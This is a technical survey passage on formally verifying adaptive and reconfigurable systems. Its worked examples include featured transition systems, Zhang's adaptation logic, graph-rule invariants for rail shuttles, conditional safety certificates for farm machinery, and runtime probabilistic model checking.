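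Suppose a subsystem has four components with five configurations each, and its designers group the 625 combinations into three outer configurations: measured, estimated and off. A car with four such subsystems has about 150 billion internal combinations but only 3⁴ = 81 outer ones. Engineers can check the 625 combinations in each subsystem and then the 81 between subsystems, for a total of 2,581.

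For this to be valid, every internal combination must belong to exactly one outer configuration, including combinations that last only a few cycles while the components adapt to each other. Whatever other components rely on in an outer configuration must also hold for every combination inside it. Adler, Schaefer and colleagues therefore define mathematically how the components run, so that engineers can formally verify critical requirements on the adaptation behaviour.

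Grouping hides differences that might be useful. If "estimated" covers both a good and a poor estimate of the yaw rate, other components have to allow for the poor one, and the car may lose a function that the good estimate would have supported. Splitting "estimated" in two would restore the distinction but increase the number of outer combinations from 81 to 4⁴ = 256.

### Checking a whole family in one search

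The number of variants of a product can similarly grow exponentially, since n optional features allow up to 2ⁿ variants. JHipster, a generator for web applications, has 48 features and 26,256 valid variants. *A Decade of Featured Transition Systems* (Cordy, Devroey and colleagues, 2019) describes an effort to test them all, which took eight person-months to set up and 4,376 hours of computing. Nobody could do the same for the Linux kernel, which has more than 10,000 features.

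Much of this work is repetition, because the variants share most of their behaviour. *Model Checking Lots of Systems* (Classen, Heymans and colleagues, 2010) avoids the repetition with a *featured transition system*, a single model of all the variants in which each transition is labelled with the features that enable it. The paper's running example is a drinks machine. The simplified version below has three optional features (FreeDrinks, Tea and Cancel) and therefore 2³ = 8 variants.

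| Transition | What happens | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting → Choosing | the customer pays | without FreeDrinks |
| Waiting → Choosing | the customer starts without paying | with FreeDrinks |
| Choosing → Serving | the customer selects soda | all |
| Choosing → Serving | the customer selects tea | with Tea |
| Choosing → Waiting | the customer cancels and gets a coin back | with Cancel |
| Serving → Waiting | the machine hands over the drink | all |

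Suppose the property is that the machine never gives a coin back to a customer who has not paid, and that the model records the payment until the customer selects a drink. The search keeps track of which variants can reach each state:

1. All eight variants start in Waiting.
2. The four without FreeDrinks reach Choosing with a payment, and the four with FreeDrinks reach it without one.
3. From Choosing with a payment, selecting soda takes four variants to Serving. Selecting tea takes two of the same four there, which adds nothing, so the search does not follow that branch any further.
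4. From Choosing without a payment, selecting soda takes the other four variants to Serving. The search continues from Serving for these four only.
5. Cancelling from Choosing without a payment returns a coin that nobody paid. This is possible only in variants with both FreeDrinks and Cancel.

One search shows that the property holds for six of the eight variants and fails for the two that have both FreeDrinks and Cancel, one with tea and one without. Neither feature causes the fault on its own. The machine in the paper allows the same sequence of events. The program never has to list the variants, because it can store a set of them as a condition such as "FreeDrinks and Cancel".

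The search gives the same answer for each variant as a separate check would, but only because it takes the labels into account. An ordinary model checker that ignored them would include runs in which the machine charges one customer and gives the next a free drink. As Classen and colleagues point out, no machine in the family can do this.

The savings were measured on the controller of a water pump in a mine, which has to keep the shaft dry without running the pump when there is too much methane. With 64 variants, a single search was on average 3.5 times as fast as checking the variants one by one. In the best case the time fell from 58 seconds to 8. With only four variants the gain was about 20%, and for one property with many violations the single search was slower, at 38 seconds versus 26.

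In the worst case, every variant behaves differently from the start, so the search splits into one branch per variant and also has to keep working out which variants each condition allows. Cordy and colleagues acknowledge that the search's theoretical worst case is worse than that of checking each variant separately, though the search has tended to be faster in experiments.

Decision diagrams can store the features too. *Symbolic Model Checking of Software Product Lines* (Classen, Heymans and colleagues, 2011) treats sets of variants as conditions on yes-or-no variables, one for each feature, so the checker can process many variants and states together. In tests on a family of lift controllers, this was over a hundred times faster for certain properties than running the standard diagram-based check on each variant. The paper's logic can also restrict a property to some variants, for example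 to state that fast wiping is impossible in all variants of a windscreen wiper without the high-quality rain sensor.

### Features that change while the system runs

Each variant of the drinks machine has a fixed set of features. In a *dynamic software product line*, the system can switch features on and off while it runs, and each permitted set of active features is a configuration. Checking each variant separately is then not enough. Suppose the designers of the drinks machine forbid FreeDrinks and Cancel together, so that all six remaining variants satisfy the property. If the machine can replace FreeDrinks with Cancel while a customer is choosing, someone who started without paying can still cancel and collect a coin. The model therefore needs transitions that switch features on and off.

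Cordy, Classen and colleagues (2013), in *Model checking adaptive software with featured transition systems*, extended the method to such systems. They provide one language for modelling the adaptive system and the constraints on it, and another for stating its requirements. They designed their algorithms both to report violations and to determine how the system must reconfigure itself to satisfy the requirements. For the drinks machine, a suitable answer would be to switch features only while waiting for a customer.

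In *Formal Modelling and Analysis of a Self-Adaptive Robotic System* (2023), Päßler, ter Beek and colleagues applied family-based checking to an underwater robot that inspects pipelines. They modelled the robot's functions as features and each valid combination of features as a member of a family. They modelled the adaptation logic as a separate layer that switches between members as conditions in the water and inside the robot change. They used ProFeat, a model checker for families of probabilistic systems, which can calculate whether an undesirable event can happen and how likely it is. The accuracy of these likelihoods depends on the probabilities the modellers supply, such as how often conditions change.

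### Building fewer configurations

Adler's 2013 thesis reduces the number of configurations at design time, since each one costs money and offers different features. The engineers discussed so far took the system's configurations as given and looked for ways to check them with less effort.

Engineers first describe what makes a configuration of the system reasonable, and an automated analysis finds all the reasonable ones. According to Adler, earlier methods could find only some of the valid configurations, so designers could not know whether they had overlooked a better one. The engineers then model the environment the system will operate in and select the set of configurations with the best trade-off between utility and cost. The finished system switches only between those.

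If the system itself is restricted to fewer configurations, a proof that covers them applies to it directly, with no need to argue that results carry over from a reduced model. But when an unusual combination of faults occurs, the best response may be a configuration that the designers left out, and the system then has to use a worse one. How often this happens depends on how well the designers' model of the environment matches actual conditions.

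### Letting a learned model choose what to check

Systems that choose their configuration while running have to check the possible adaptations against current conditions. If there are many adaptations, the check may not finish before the system has to act.

Danny Weyns and colleagues have studied this problem on DeltaIoT, a network of battery-powered sensors that pass messages by radio to a central gateway. The network has to limit lost messages and energy use while interference and traffic vary. It adapts by changing how the sensors transmit and which routes the messages take. A small version of the network has 216 possible configurations, and a larger one has 4,096.

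In *Reducing large adaptation spaces in self-adaptive systems using classical machine learning* (2022), Quin, Weyns and Gheibi trained a model on the results of earlier checks to predict which options would meet the network's goals, so that the system checks only those. They reported that, on this network and a second application, learning could cut both the number of options to check and the decision time by over 90%, with a negligible effect on how well the systems met their goals. For the larger network, a 90% reduction would leave about 410 of the 4,096 options.

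Slicing deletes a part only if it provably cannot matter, whereas a learned model discards an option because similar options did badly before. The model can be wrong, especially when conditions differ from those in its training data. The system still checks an option before adopting it, so a wrong prediction is more likely to make it miss a good option than adopt a bad one unchecked. But the discarded options might include the only one that meets the goals, and because they were never checked, the result no longer covers the whole adaptation space.

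## Checking the passage from one configuration to another

Even if engineers check every configuration, they still have to check how the system changes from one to another. The brief mismatch after the lighting system's dimmer failed did little harm, but in other systems a faulty transition between two correct configurations can lose data or break a safety rule.

### Packets caught in a change of encoding

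Suppose a sender encodes packets and a receiver decodes them, each using either an old method or a new one. The receiver can read every packet as long as both sides use the same method. A packet takes two cycles to arrive, and both sides switch to the new method at the start of cycle 3.

| Cycle | Packet sent | Packet arriving | Receiver's method | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, old encoding | none | old | – |
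| 2 | 2, old encoding | none | old | – |
| 3 | 3, new encoding | 1, old encoding | new | no |
| 4 | 4, new encoding | 2, old encoding | new | no |
| 5 | 5, new encoding | 3, new encoding | new | yes |

The receiver loses packets 1 and 2, although the two sides changed at the same moment. Separate checks of the old and new configurations would miss this fault if each started with an empty network, because the fault comes from packets in transit during the change. A model checker can find it if the model includes those packets and the change itself. The property AG(a packet arrives → the receiver can read it) then fails in cycle 3.

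The receiver could wait two cycles before changing, but this works only if the delay is always two cycles. It could instead change when the first packet in the new encoding arrives. That works with any delay if packets cannot overtake each other and at least one new packet gets through.

### Three ways for old and new behaviour to meet

To state what a correct passage is, Zhang and Cheng (2006), in *Using temporal logic to specify adaptive program semantics*, extended temporal logic with an operator for adaptation. Zhang (2007), in *A Formal Approach to Providing Assurance to Dynamically Adaptive Software*, uses it to define three kinds of passage:

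- In *one-point adaptation*, the program finishes what the old configuration has begun and then changes in a single step. The old configuration must reach such a moment without help.
- In *guided adaptation*, the program first restricts its old behaviour, for example by refusing new packets, so that it is sure to reach such a moment.
- In *overlap adaptation*, the new behaviour starts before the old has ended, and a restriction stops them from interfering with each other. This suits services that cannot pause.

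Zhang chose overlap adaptation for a component that encrypts live audio and video and has to change its encryption method. After the request to change, the component stops accepting packets for the old encryption. It sends packets with the new encryption only after all the old ones have gone out, which simplifies the receiver's task.

The operator itself is written φ ⇀ ψ, "φ adapts to ψ". A run satisfies it if someone could cut the run in two so that the first part satisfies φ and the rest satisfies ψ. Engineers can also put a condition on the two states on either side of the cut. With S for the requirements on the old configuration, T for those on the new one and R for the restriction, the first two kinds of passage are:

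- one-point: (S ∧ F request) ⇀ T
- guided: (S ∧ (F request ⇀ R)) ⇀ T

Temporal logic normally describes endless runs, but the part before the cut is finite, so Zhang's definition treats it as if its last state repeated forever. The program can therefore leave the old configuration only when it has met all its obligations there. Suppose S requires the program to eventually send every packet it reads. If the cut came after the program had read a packet but before it had sent it, the program would never send that packet in the extended run, so the first part would violate S.

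Zhang proves that the extended logic can express the same properties as ordinary linear temporal logic, so the operator only makes them easier to write and read. A later proposal, *Model checking of adaptive programs with mode-extended linear temporal logic*, instead adds elements that refer to the program's modes and translates the result for the existing model checker NuSMV.

Some properties carry over in all three kinds of passage. If S and T both guarantee that no state satisfies some bad condition, then so does a program that adapts correctly from one to the other. The same is true of properties of the form "whenever α happens, β eventually follows". Other properties may not carry over. For example, "the alarm sounds at most once" can be true of each part of a run but false of the whole run, if the alarm sounds once in each part.

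The first of these results assumes that the part of the run after the cut satisfies T. In the example it does not, because old packets are still arriving, so the lost packets do not contradict the result, even though "no unreadable packet arrives" held in both configurations. Engineers still have to check that the program they designed satisfies the adaptation formula.

### A fault in an audio protocol

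Zhang checked such a passage in a protocol that sends audio over an unreliable wireless network. Each packet also carries compressed copies of the two packets before it, so the listener still hears a lower-quality version of the missing audio if up to two packets in a row are lost. When the network gets worse, the protocol switches to three copies.

The new sender needs three earlier copies in its buffer, but the old one keeps only two. Zhang's design recovers the third from the packet the old sender has just encoded. This works only after the old sender has encoded the packet and moved its buffer along, and before it sends the packet. Zhang calls a state *quiescent* if the program can convert it into a state of the new configuration without any later violation of the invariants. Designers can make more states quiescent so that the program can adapt sooner, but this complicates the conversion.

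The old sender might never reach a quiescent state, because it could always send the packet before moving the buffer along. Zhang therefore used guided adaptation, which blocks sending until the buffer has moved. The receiver changes when it gets the first packet from the new sender.

A model checker confirmed that the protocol tolerates the loss of two packets throughout the passage. But the property G(sender has changed → F receiver has changed) failed, because the receiver never changes if the network loses every packet after the sender's change. Zhang revised the model to send the first new packet over a reliable channel, built on acknowledgements, and the property then held.

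The model represents the network as a queue that can lose packets but not reorder them. The check therefore doesn't cover cases where an old packet arrives after a new one.

### Checking the joins separately

A program with many configurations may adapt several times in one run, in any order. Checking the whole program at once takes a lot of memory. To avoid this, Zhang, Goldsby and Cheng (2009) model an adaptive program as a collection of non-adaptive programs and a set of adaptations between them. The method Zhang developed for checking such programs piece by piece is easiest to follow on a network router with two configurations. In safe mode, the router forwards packets only to trusted nodes. In normal mode it can use any node, but it has to encrypt a packet before sending it to an untrusted one. The check has four steps:

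1. Check each configuration alone against its own requirements.
2. For each state, work out what must hold from there on for the configuration to meet its requirements. For example, once normal mode has chosen an untrusted node, it must not send the packet until it has encrypted it.
3. Carry these obligations across each adaptation to the state where the new configuration starts.
4. Check that what step 2 established about that state implies the obligations carried into it.

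The fourth step failed for one adaptation. The router could switch to safe mode after choosing an untrusted node but before encrypting the packet, so it could leave normal mode with an obligation unmet. The program passed once Zhang removed that adaptation. The router can still return to safe mode, but only before it chooses where to send the packet.

Zhang compared the method with two alternatives: checking the whole program at once, and checking every pair of configurations. For n configurations of similar size, with few states involved in the adaptations, the costs grow as follows:

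| Method | Time | Memory | Covers repeated adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program | n | n | yes |
| Every pair | n² | constant | no |
| Piece by piece | n | constant | yes |

Checking configurations in pairs can miss faults because an obligation from the first configuration may still be unmet when the system moves from the second to a third. Zhang describes the piece-by-piece method as reducing the resources needed by a factor of n. The saving over checking the whole program is in memory, which is usually what limits model checking. In tests with 2 to 200 configurations, the method was slightly slower than the whole-program check, but its memory use stayed almost constant.

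The larger test programs were copies of one small program joined together, so they are better evidence of how the work of checking grows than of how well the method works on 200 different configurations. The states and transitions involved in adaptation also made up only about 1% of the small program. If they made up most of a program, checking it in pieces would save much less work. The method can also raise false alarms, but engineers who change one configuration need to recheck only that configuration and the adaptations into and out of it.

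### Proving the fallback instead of the main function

A reliable switch can also reduce how much engineers have to prove about the configurations. Strunk and Knight (2006), in *Dependability through Assured Reconfiguration in Embedded System Software*, observe that only a small subset of a system's desirable properties may be necessary for it to be dependable. If the system can reconfigure to a simpler function, its main function can have less strict dependability requirements than the whole system. By the same reasoning, engineers can pair a controller they cannot verify with a verified fallback.

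This makes the switch critical to safety. Consider an autopilot that falls back to a simpler version, which the engineers have proved safe provided that it starts with the wings nearly level. If the main version fails during a turn, that proof does not yet apply. The engineers need to show three further things:

- Before the change, the system detects the failure while the aircraft can still recover.
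- During the change, something levels the wings and keeps the aircraft within safe limits.
- After the change, the wings are nearly level when the simpler version takes over.

Proving all this again for every system would take a lot of work. Strunk and Knight (2004) therefore provide a framework for formal verification in which developers use properties of the individual applications to show general properties of the reconfiguration. Their example comes from NASA's Runway Incursion Prevention System.

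### A weaker rule during the passage

While the autopilot is levelling the wings, the aircraft meets the requirements of neither version. *Adaptability Checking in Multi-Level Complex Systems* (Merelli, Paoletti and Tesei, 2014) includes such a period in its definition of adaptation. In its model, each configuration places constraints on the system's states. Adaptation begins only when no possible next state satisfies the current constraints, and it ends as soon as the system reaches a state that satisfies those of a target configuration. During adaptation, only a weaker invariant has to hold.

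Suppose a delivery vehicle has a cruising configuration, for speeds of 3 to 5 metres per second, and a crawling configuration, for speeds up to 1 metre per second. An obstacle forces it to slow from 3 to 2, a speed neither configuration covers. The invariant J for the passage is that the vehicle stays in its lane. On a dry floor it slows to 1 and starts crawling, but on a wet floor it may slide out of its lane before reaching that speed.

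This vehicle is *weakly adaptable*, which means that it can adapt successfully on some path. It is not *strongly adaptable*, because that requires success on every path. For a single passage, the difference comes down to one letter:

- weak: E(J until the vehicle is crawling)
- strong: A(J until the vehicle is crawling)

The first version of the audio protocol had the same weakness. The receiver changed on some paths, but not on those where the network lost every new packet.

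The appropriate notion depends on who or what selects the path. If the software can choose how to brake, weak adaptability shows that a safe choice exists, and the designers can then try to make the software take it. If the floor determines the outcome, strong adaptability is required. Merelli and colleagues prove that ordinary model checking can decide both.

The result also depends on the invariant J. Engineers can set J to "true", which permits anything during the passage. Strong adaptability then shows that the vehicle always ends up crawling, but the vehicle may have left its lane on the way.

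### Deadlines during the switch

A passage can also fail by taking too long. Real-time software has to finish each task by a deadline, and its configurations are usually called modes. Suppose the old mode runs task A, which needs 6 milliseconds of processor time in every 10, and the new mode runs task B, which needs 7 in every 10. Either task fits on its own.

Task A starts at time 0. At time 1 the system requests the new mode, and the first run of B must finish by time 11. A still needs 5 milliseconds and B needs 7, so there are 12 milliseconds of work to do in 10. If A finishes first, at time 6, B finishes at time 13 and misses its deadline by 2 milliseconds. The next run of B becomes ready at time 11 and finishes at time 20, before its deadline at 21. Checking either mode alone would not predict the single missed deadline, because work left over from the old mode causes it.

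A *mode-change protocol* is a set of rules for when old tasks stop and new ones start. Under one protocol, the system could abandon A at time 1 so that B finishes at time 8, but any work that depends on A's result is lost. Under another, the system could let A finish and release B only at time 6, with a deadline of 16. B then meets its deadline, but the new mode starts 5 milliseconds later, and the engineers have to show that the system can tolerate the delay.

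da Fontoura, do Nascimento and colleagues, in *Timing Assurance of Avionic Reconfiguration Schemes using Formal Analysis*, apply model checking to timing in aircraft electronics. When a computing module fails, their system moves its applications to working modules. They determine the feasible reconfigurations in advance, so that the aircraft already has an expected configuration for each foreseen situation.

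The adapt operator cannot express such limits, because it describes only the order of events. Zhang therefore also defined a version of the logic with real-time constraints.

### A new fault before the last adaptation has finished

If an adaptation takes time, its progress is part of the system's state. *Reducing Run-Time Adaptation Space via Analysis of Possible Utility Bounds* (Stevens and Bagheri, 2020) describes a messaging system that can start extra publishers, which collect audio, and extra relays, which distribute it. With one or two of each, there are four configurations. Starting either takes one time step, so the model also records whether a publisher is starting and whether a relay is starting. This raises the number of combinations from 4 to 16. A model like this can include events that occur during an adaptation, such as a relay failing while a publisher is starting.

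Without such states, a proof may cover only adaptations that run to completion undisturbed. Stability is similarly limited to cases where the inputs stop changing. If every chain ends within three cycles and faults are always at least five cycles apart, the system settles before each new fault. But the spacing of faults is an assumption about the hardware, and a single power failure can disable several sensors at once.

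If a step fails under Zhang's protocol for carrying out adaptations, the system can retry or roll back to the old configuration. The model behind the piece-by-piece check does not allow rollback, however. It forbids cycles within an adaptation and any transition from a half-finished adaptation back to the old configuration, which ensures that every adaptation reaches its target. Engineers who want to check rollback could treat the half-finished condition as a separate configuration, with one adaptation leading forward and another leading back. They would then have to state what the system must guarantee in that configuration.

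## When the configurations cannot be listed in advance

All the methods described so far start from a known set of components with known configurations. Some systems have no such set, because they gain functions after sale or connect temporarily to other systems. *Towards the Adoption of Model-based Engineering for the Development of Safety-critical Systems* (Zeller, Ratiu and Höfig, 2021) describes the configurations of such systems over their lifetime as "unknown and potentially infinite".

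Farm machinery has this problem. Some balers can control the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls them, and the two machines may come from different manufacturers. If farmers can choose among 50 tractors, 50 implements, 10 control terminals and 10 positioning units, there are 250,000 combinations, and each new tractor adds 5,000 more. According to *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022), engineers cannot check all configurations of vehicle platoons or robot fleets in advance either, because these systems combine the available services freely.

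A railway may have to work with any number of vehicles on any track layout, so the number of configurations has no upper limit. In other cases the designers know every configuration but not how the environment will behave, such as how often a remote service will fail next year.

### Rules that cannot produce a forbidden arrangement

RailCab was a research project on small autonomous rail shuttles that save energy by driving close together in convoys. *Symbolic Invariant Verification for Systems with Dynamic Structural Adaptation* (Becker, Beyer and colleagues, 2006) uses it to develop a method that covers any number of shuttles. The method represents each arrangement as a graph whose nodes are shuttles and tracks, with links such as "shuttle A is on track 1". Adaptations and movements are rules that replace one small piece of the graph with another.

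The engineers describe accidents and hazards as *forbidden patterns*, which are small graphs that must never appear inside the large one. They then look for an *inductive invariant*, a property that no rule can break: whenever a graph is safe and a rule changes it, the new graph is safe too. If the starting graph is safe, every reachable graph must be safe, and nobody has to list them. The program checks each pair of a rule and a forbidden pattern as follows:

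1. Overlap the result of the rule with the forbidden pattern in every possible way. They must share at least one node, since otherwise the rule could not have created the pattern.
2. Undo the rule in each overlap to get the arrangement just before it.
3. If that earlier arrangement already contains a forbidden pattern, or a rule with higher priority would have applied instead, discard the case. Any other case is a counterexample.

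There are finitely many rules, patterns and overlaps, so this check ends even if the system has infinitely many reachable graphs. A simplified version of the shuttle system has three rules and no places where tracks join:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Set off | A stands on track 1, and track 2 is empty or the shuttle on it is already leaving | A is heading for track 2 |
| Arrive | A is heading for track 2, which is empty | A stands on track 2 |
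| Crash | A is heading for track 2, where B stands still | A and B are both on track 2 |

The Crash rule describes what can physically happen, so engineers who left it out would be assuming what they want to prove. The forbidden pattern is two shuttles on one track. Set off cannot create it, because it moves no shuttle to another track, and Arrive cannot create it, because it applies only if track 2 is empty. But undoing Crash gives an arrangement in which A is heading for track 2 and B is standing there. The program treats this arrangement as safe, because no two shuttles share a track yet, and reports a counterexample because Crash leads from it to the forbidden pattern.

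This is a false alarm. A could have set off only if track 2 was empty or B was already leaving, so the system never reaches this arrangement. The program reports it anyway because it checks every graph without a forbidden pattern, including graphs the system can't reach.

Engineers can remove the false alarm by adding a second forbidden pattern, in which a shuttle is heading for a track where another stands still. The arrangement before the crash is now forbidden, so the program discards the case. The program also has to check that no rule creates the new pattern. The "Set off" rule cannot create it, because of its condition. The "Arrive" rule could create it only if a second shuttle reached track 2 while A was heading there. Tracks do not join here, so that shuttle must have come from track 1, where it would have shared a track with A, and the earlier arrangement was therefore already forbidden.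 If tracks could join, the program would find a real fault here, and shuttles would need a rule for giving way, which the full model has.

Of the full model's 19 forbidden patterns, one describes the accident, three describe hazards, and 15 exclude malformed graphs, such as one with a shuttle on two tracks at once, by limiting how many links of each kind there can be. The program found the expected collisions when it checked only the physical rules, and it proved the full model correct. This took 34 minutes with ordinary graph operations and five minutes with decision diagrams, on a 933-megahertz processor. The hardest pair of rule and pattern took 744 seconds with graph operations and 11.2 with decision diagrams, but graph operations were faster for one fairly large pair, at 7 seconds versus 13.1.

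Becker and colleagues also tried listing the reachable graphs for one layout of 15 tracks. This took two minutes with three shuttles, seven minutes with four and 55 minutes with five, and was intractable with more than five. A finished run covers only that layout and starting position, whereas the five-minute proof covers any layout and any number of shuttles, provided the system starts without a forbidden pattern. The proof leaves out exact timing. It assumes that shuttles have about ten times as long to set up their coordination as they need to react to each other once it exists.

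### Looking further back

Finding the missing patterns by hand can be difficult. *k-induction* reduces this work by undoing up to k steps instead of one. Schneider, Maximova and Giese (2022), in *Invariant Analysis for Multi-Agent Graph Transformation Systems using k-Induction*, use shuttles that must never drive fast over a construction site. A warning stands four tracks ahead of each site, and a fast shuttle that passes it slows down. Suppose the site is on track 5 and the warning is between tracks 1 and 2. The program starts from a violation and works backwards:

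- A fast shuttle on track 5 must have been fast on track 4.
- Before that it must have been fast on track 3, and before that on track 2.
- It cannot have come from track 1, because it would have passed the warning and slowed down.

The fourth step back is impossible, which proves the property. A one-step check would have stopped at the fast shuttle on track 4 and raised a false alarm. The proof assumes that every site has its warning and that no fast shuttle starts between a warning and its site.

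The procedure confirms the property if no backward path is left, and refutes it if a path reaches a permitted starting state. If neither has happened after k steps, it gives no verdict, and the engineers can try a larger k or add assumptions. No automatic method can settle every case, because graph rules can simulate any computer program.

With many shuttles, the program could use its k steps to undo four movements of four distant shuttles without finding out how the fast one reached the site. Schneider, Maximova and Giese therefore discard steps by shuttles unconnected to the violation. They also discard arrangements containing a shuttle that could not have got where it is, along with later arrangements that depend on them. They prove that this never removes a real violation, but they leave the implementation to future work, so nobody can yet compare its speed with the 2006 program's.

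Another approach merges nodes. *Towards A Shape Analysis for Graph Transformation Systems* (Steenken, Wehrheim and Wonisch, 2010) represents possibly infinitely many nodes by a single summary node, which produces a *shape graph*. It demonstrates this on a railway example too.

### Certificates with conditions

The shuttle method requires one set of rules for the whole system. A tractor manufacturer and a baler manufacturer may have developed their machines separately, and neither may know how safe the other's functions are. Existing products avoid the problem by working only in fixed pairs that the manufacturers have analysed together.

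*Conditional Safety Certification of Open Adaptive Systems* (Schneider and Trapp, 2013) proposes that each machine carry a certificate stating what the machine guarantees and under which conditions. *WAP: Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) works through an example in which a round baler steers a tractor along the rows of cut grass and stops it to eject each finished bale. One hazard is that the tractor starts moving by itself when it should be standing still.

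The agricultural safety standard grades protection against such hazards by letter, with level d stricter than level c. In the example, starting from standstill requires level d near housing, where bystanders are present for 1–10% of the operating time. Level c is enough elsewhere, where they are present for 0.1–1% of the time. The baler's certificate therefore has three guarantee levels: full automation anywhere, full automation only in certain areas, and a very restricted mode that is always available.

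Each guarantee is a yes-or-no condition with two kinds of input. *Demands* are guarantees the machine needs from other machines, and *runtime evidence* is anything else it has to check on the spot. Suppose the rules are:

- Full: the tractor guarantees level d.
- Limited: the tractor guarantees at least level c, and the position check confirms that no housing is near.
- Restricted: no condition.

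| Tractor guarantees | Confirmed away from housing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| level d | no | full automation |
| level c | yes | full automation in this area |
| level c | no | no automated steering or starting from standstill |

Before sale, the people who design and certify the baler identify the hazards, decide on the guarantee levels and build a safety argument showing that each guarantee holds whenever its conditions are met. Safety experts or an independent body check the argument by hand and issue the certificate. When the farmer connects the machines, their computers only fill in the inputs, so nobody needs to have analysed that particular pair in advance. The computers start with devices that need nothing from other devices and pass the resulting guarantees upwards to the baling application, which takes the best guarantee whose condition holds.

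Two safe machines can still be dangerous together, so some evidence has to cover the combination. For example, if the safety argument relies on two independent position readings, the machines have to check that the readings come from different receivers. The position check in the table also has to be safe, because a map that omits a new housing estate would allow full automation next to the estate. The machines need a shared vocabulary for hazards and guarantees, which an industry has to standardise.

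Guarantees may change while the machines are working. If the tractor loses a sensor and drops from level d to level c near housing, the baler has to stop steering. The certificate establishes which mode is permitted, but the engineers still have to check the switch to that mode.

Shared information can also make a system more efficient. *Engineering a sustainable world by enhancing the scope of systems of systems* (2024) gives the example of a truck that follows another closely to reduce air resistance. If the follower does not know how hard the leader can brake, it has to assume that the leader has the best possible brakes. Suppose both drive at 80 kilometres per hour and start braking at the same moment, and the follower can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If the leader might brake at 7, the follower needs a gap of about 14 metres. If the leader reports that it can manage only 5.5,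 a gap of 4.5 metres is enough. But if the leader can brake harder than it reported, that gap is too small.

### A model that runs alongside the system

A certificate is one kind of *model at runtime*, a model that the system keeps and uses while it operates. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* describes two ways to connect such a model to the system. In a *descriptive* connection, changes in the system update the model. For example, when a service starts to fail more often, the system records the new failure rate in the model. In a *prescriptive* connection, changes to the model alter the system, so selecting a different service in the model makes the system switch to it.

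A runtime check may also have far fewer cases to cover, because many values that were unknown during development are now known. If five settings can each take ten values, a designer has to consider 100,000 combinations. Once the system has measured four of the settings, only ten combinations remain. The result holds only for those measured values, so the system has to repeat the check when one of them changes.

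### A formula evaluated with measured values

Some requirements concern probabilities, such as "at least 97.5% of requests eventually succeed". *Probabilistic model checking* calculates these probabilities from a *Markov chain*, a model in which each transition has a probability that depends only on the current state. *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli, 2011) points out that traditional model checkers are not suited to runtime use as they are. It proposes doing most of the work in advance. Engineers derive a formula in which letters stand for the unknown probabilities, and the running system substitutes the measured values.

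Take a program that sends requests to a remote service. An attempt succeeds with probability p, has to be retried with probability r, or fails for good with probability f. If x is the probability of eventual success, a request either succeeds at once or is back where it started:

x = p + r·x, so x = p / (1 − r)

At design time the engineers expect p = 0.90, r = 0.08 and f = 0.02. This gives 0.90/0.92 = 0.978, which meets a requirement of 0.975. Later the service becomes overloaded, and the values drift to 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. The formula now gives 0.70/0.72 = 0.972, so the system has to adapt.

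Each attempt still carries a 2% risk of permanent failure, but requests now need more attempts. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the formula can also be written x = 1 − f/(1 − r). With f at 0.02, the requirement holds as long as no more than 20% of attempts need a retry.

The system can use the same formula to choose an adaptation. Suppose a second service has the values 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01. It succeeds less often at the first attempt than the original service, but its eventual success rate is 0.85/0.86 = 0.988, so switching to it meets the requirement. Yang, Jin and Li (2017), in *Achieving Adaptation for Adaptive Systems via Runtime Verification*, apply this idea to a phone application that sends people information about nearby shops. The application can locate the user by satellite or through the phone network, where the precision of the location depends on bandwidth. The method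 represents the alternatives as variables in Markov models and uses the model checker PRISM to choose between them.

For larger models, a program can derive the formula by removing intermediate states one at a time. To remove state s, it replaces each route from i through s to j with a direct transition of probability

P(i,s) × P(s,j) / (1 − P(s,s))

The division accounts for any number of returns to s, as it does for retries above. If a request needs two such services in turn, the result is p₁p₂ / ((1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)). Evaluating this takes a few operations, but with many parameters and loops the formula can become too large to use. One remedy is to split the model into fragments, as *Software Performability Analysis Using Fast Parametric Model Checking* (2022) does. *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (2012) instead proposes incremental methods for systems that keep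 changing, and implements them in an extension of PRISM.

A formula also lets engineers calculate how much each parameter matters. *Supporting Self-adaptation via Quantitative Verification and Sensitivity Analysis at Run Time*, by Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi, combines this calculation with runtime checking. At the original values in the example, an extra percentage point of permanent failures lowers eventual success by about 1.1 points, 46 times as much as an extra percentage point of retries. *Further Steps Towards Efficient Runtime Verification*, by Filieri and Ghezzi, extends the approach to costs. In the example, a request needs 1/(1 − r) attempts on average, so the drift raises the number from 1.09 to 1.39. If each attempt costs money or uses battery power, this increase may be a reason to adapt even while the success rate is acceptable.

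Sometimes an environment has no stable probabilities to measure. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a review of the field, describes using *stochastic games* for such cases. These games model the environment as an opponent that may make the worst possible choice at each step. The result doesn't depend on how often each choice occurs, but it can be very pessimistic.

If a model is too large for an exact calculation, a system can simulate it many times and estimate the probability of success from the fraction of runs that succeed. This method is called *statistical model checking*. By a standard bound, about 205,000 runs are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.003 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the model.

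### How quickly the system notices a change

The formula is exact, but its inputs are estimates. In the example, the original success rate is only 0.003 above the requirement. After 1,000 attempts, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.005, so a system could easily adapt unnecessarily or miss a real problem. After 10,000 attempts, the error falls to about 0.0015, but the service may have changed again by then.

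*Bayesian learning* reduces the noise by combining new observations with an earlier estimate. Suppose the system gives its design-time values the weight of 100 attempts: 90 successes, eight retries and two failures. The service then drifts, and the next 100 attempts bring 70 successes, 28 retries and two failures. The combined figures are 160, 36 and four, which give a success rate of 160/164 = 0.976. The system therefore does not adapt, although the true rate is now 0.972. The estimate falls below 0.975 only after another 100 attempts at the new rate.

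Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, avoid such delays with a method that raises confidence in a safety claim while no violations occur and lowers it promptly when one does. They accept that this asymmetry departs from exact Bayesian calculation. They tested the method in simulation on a driving function for construction zones that uses machine learning to detect traffic cones.

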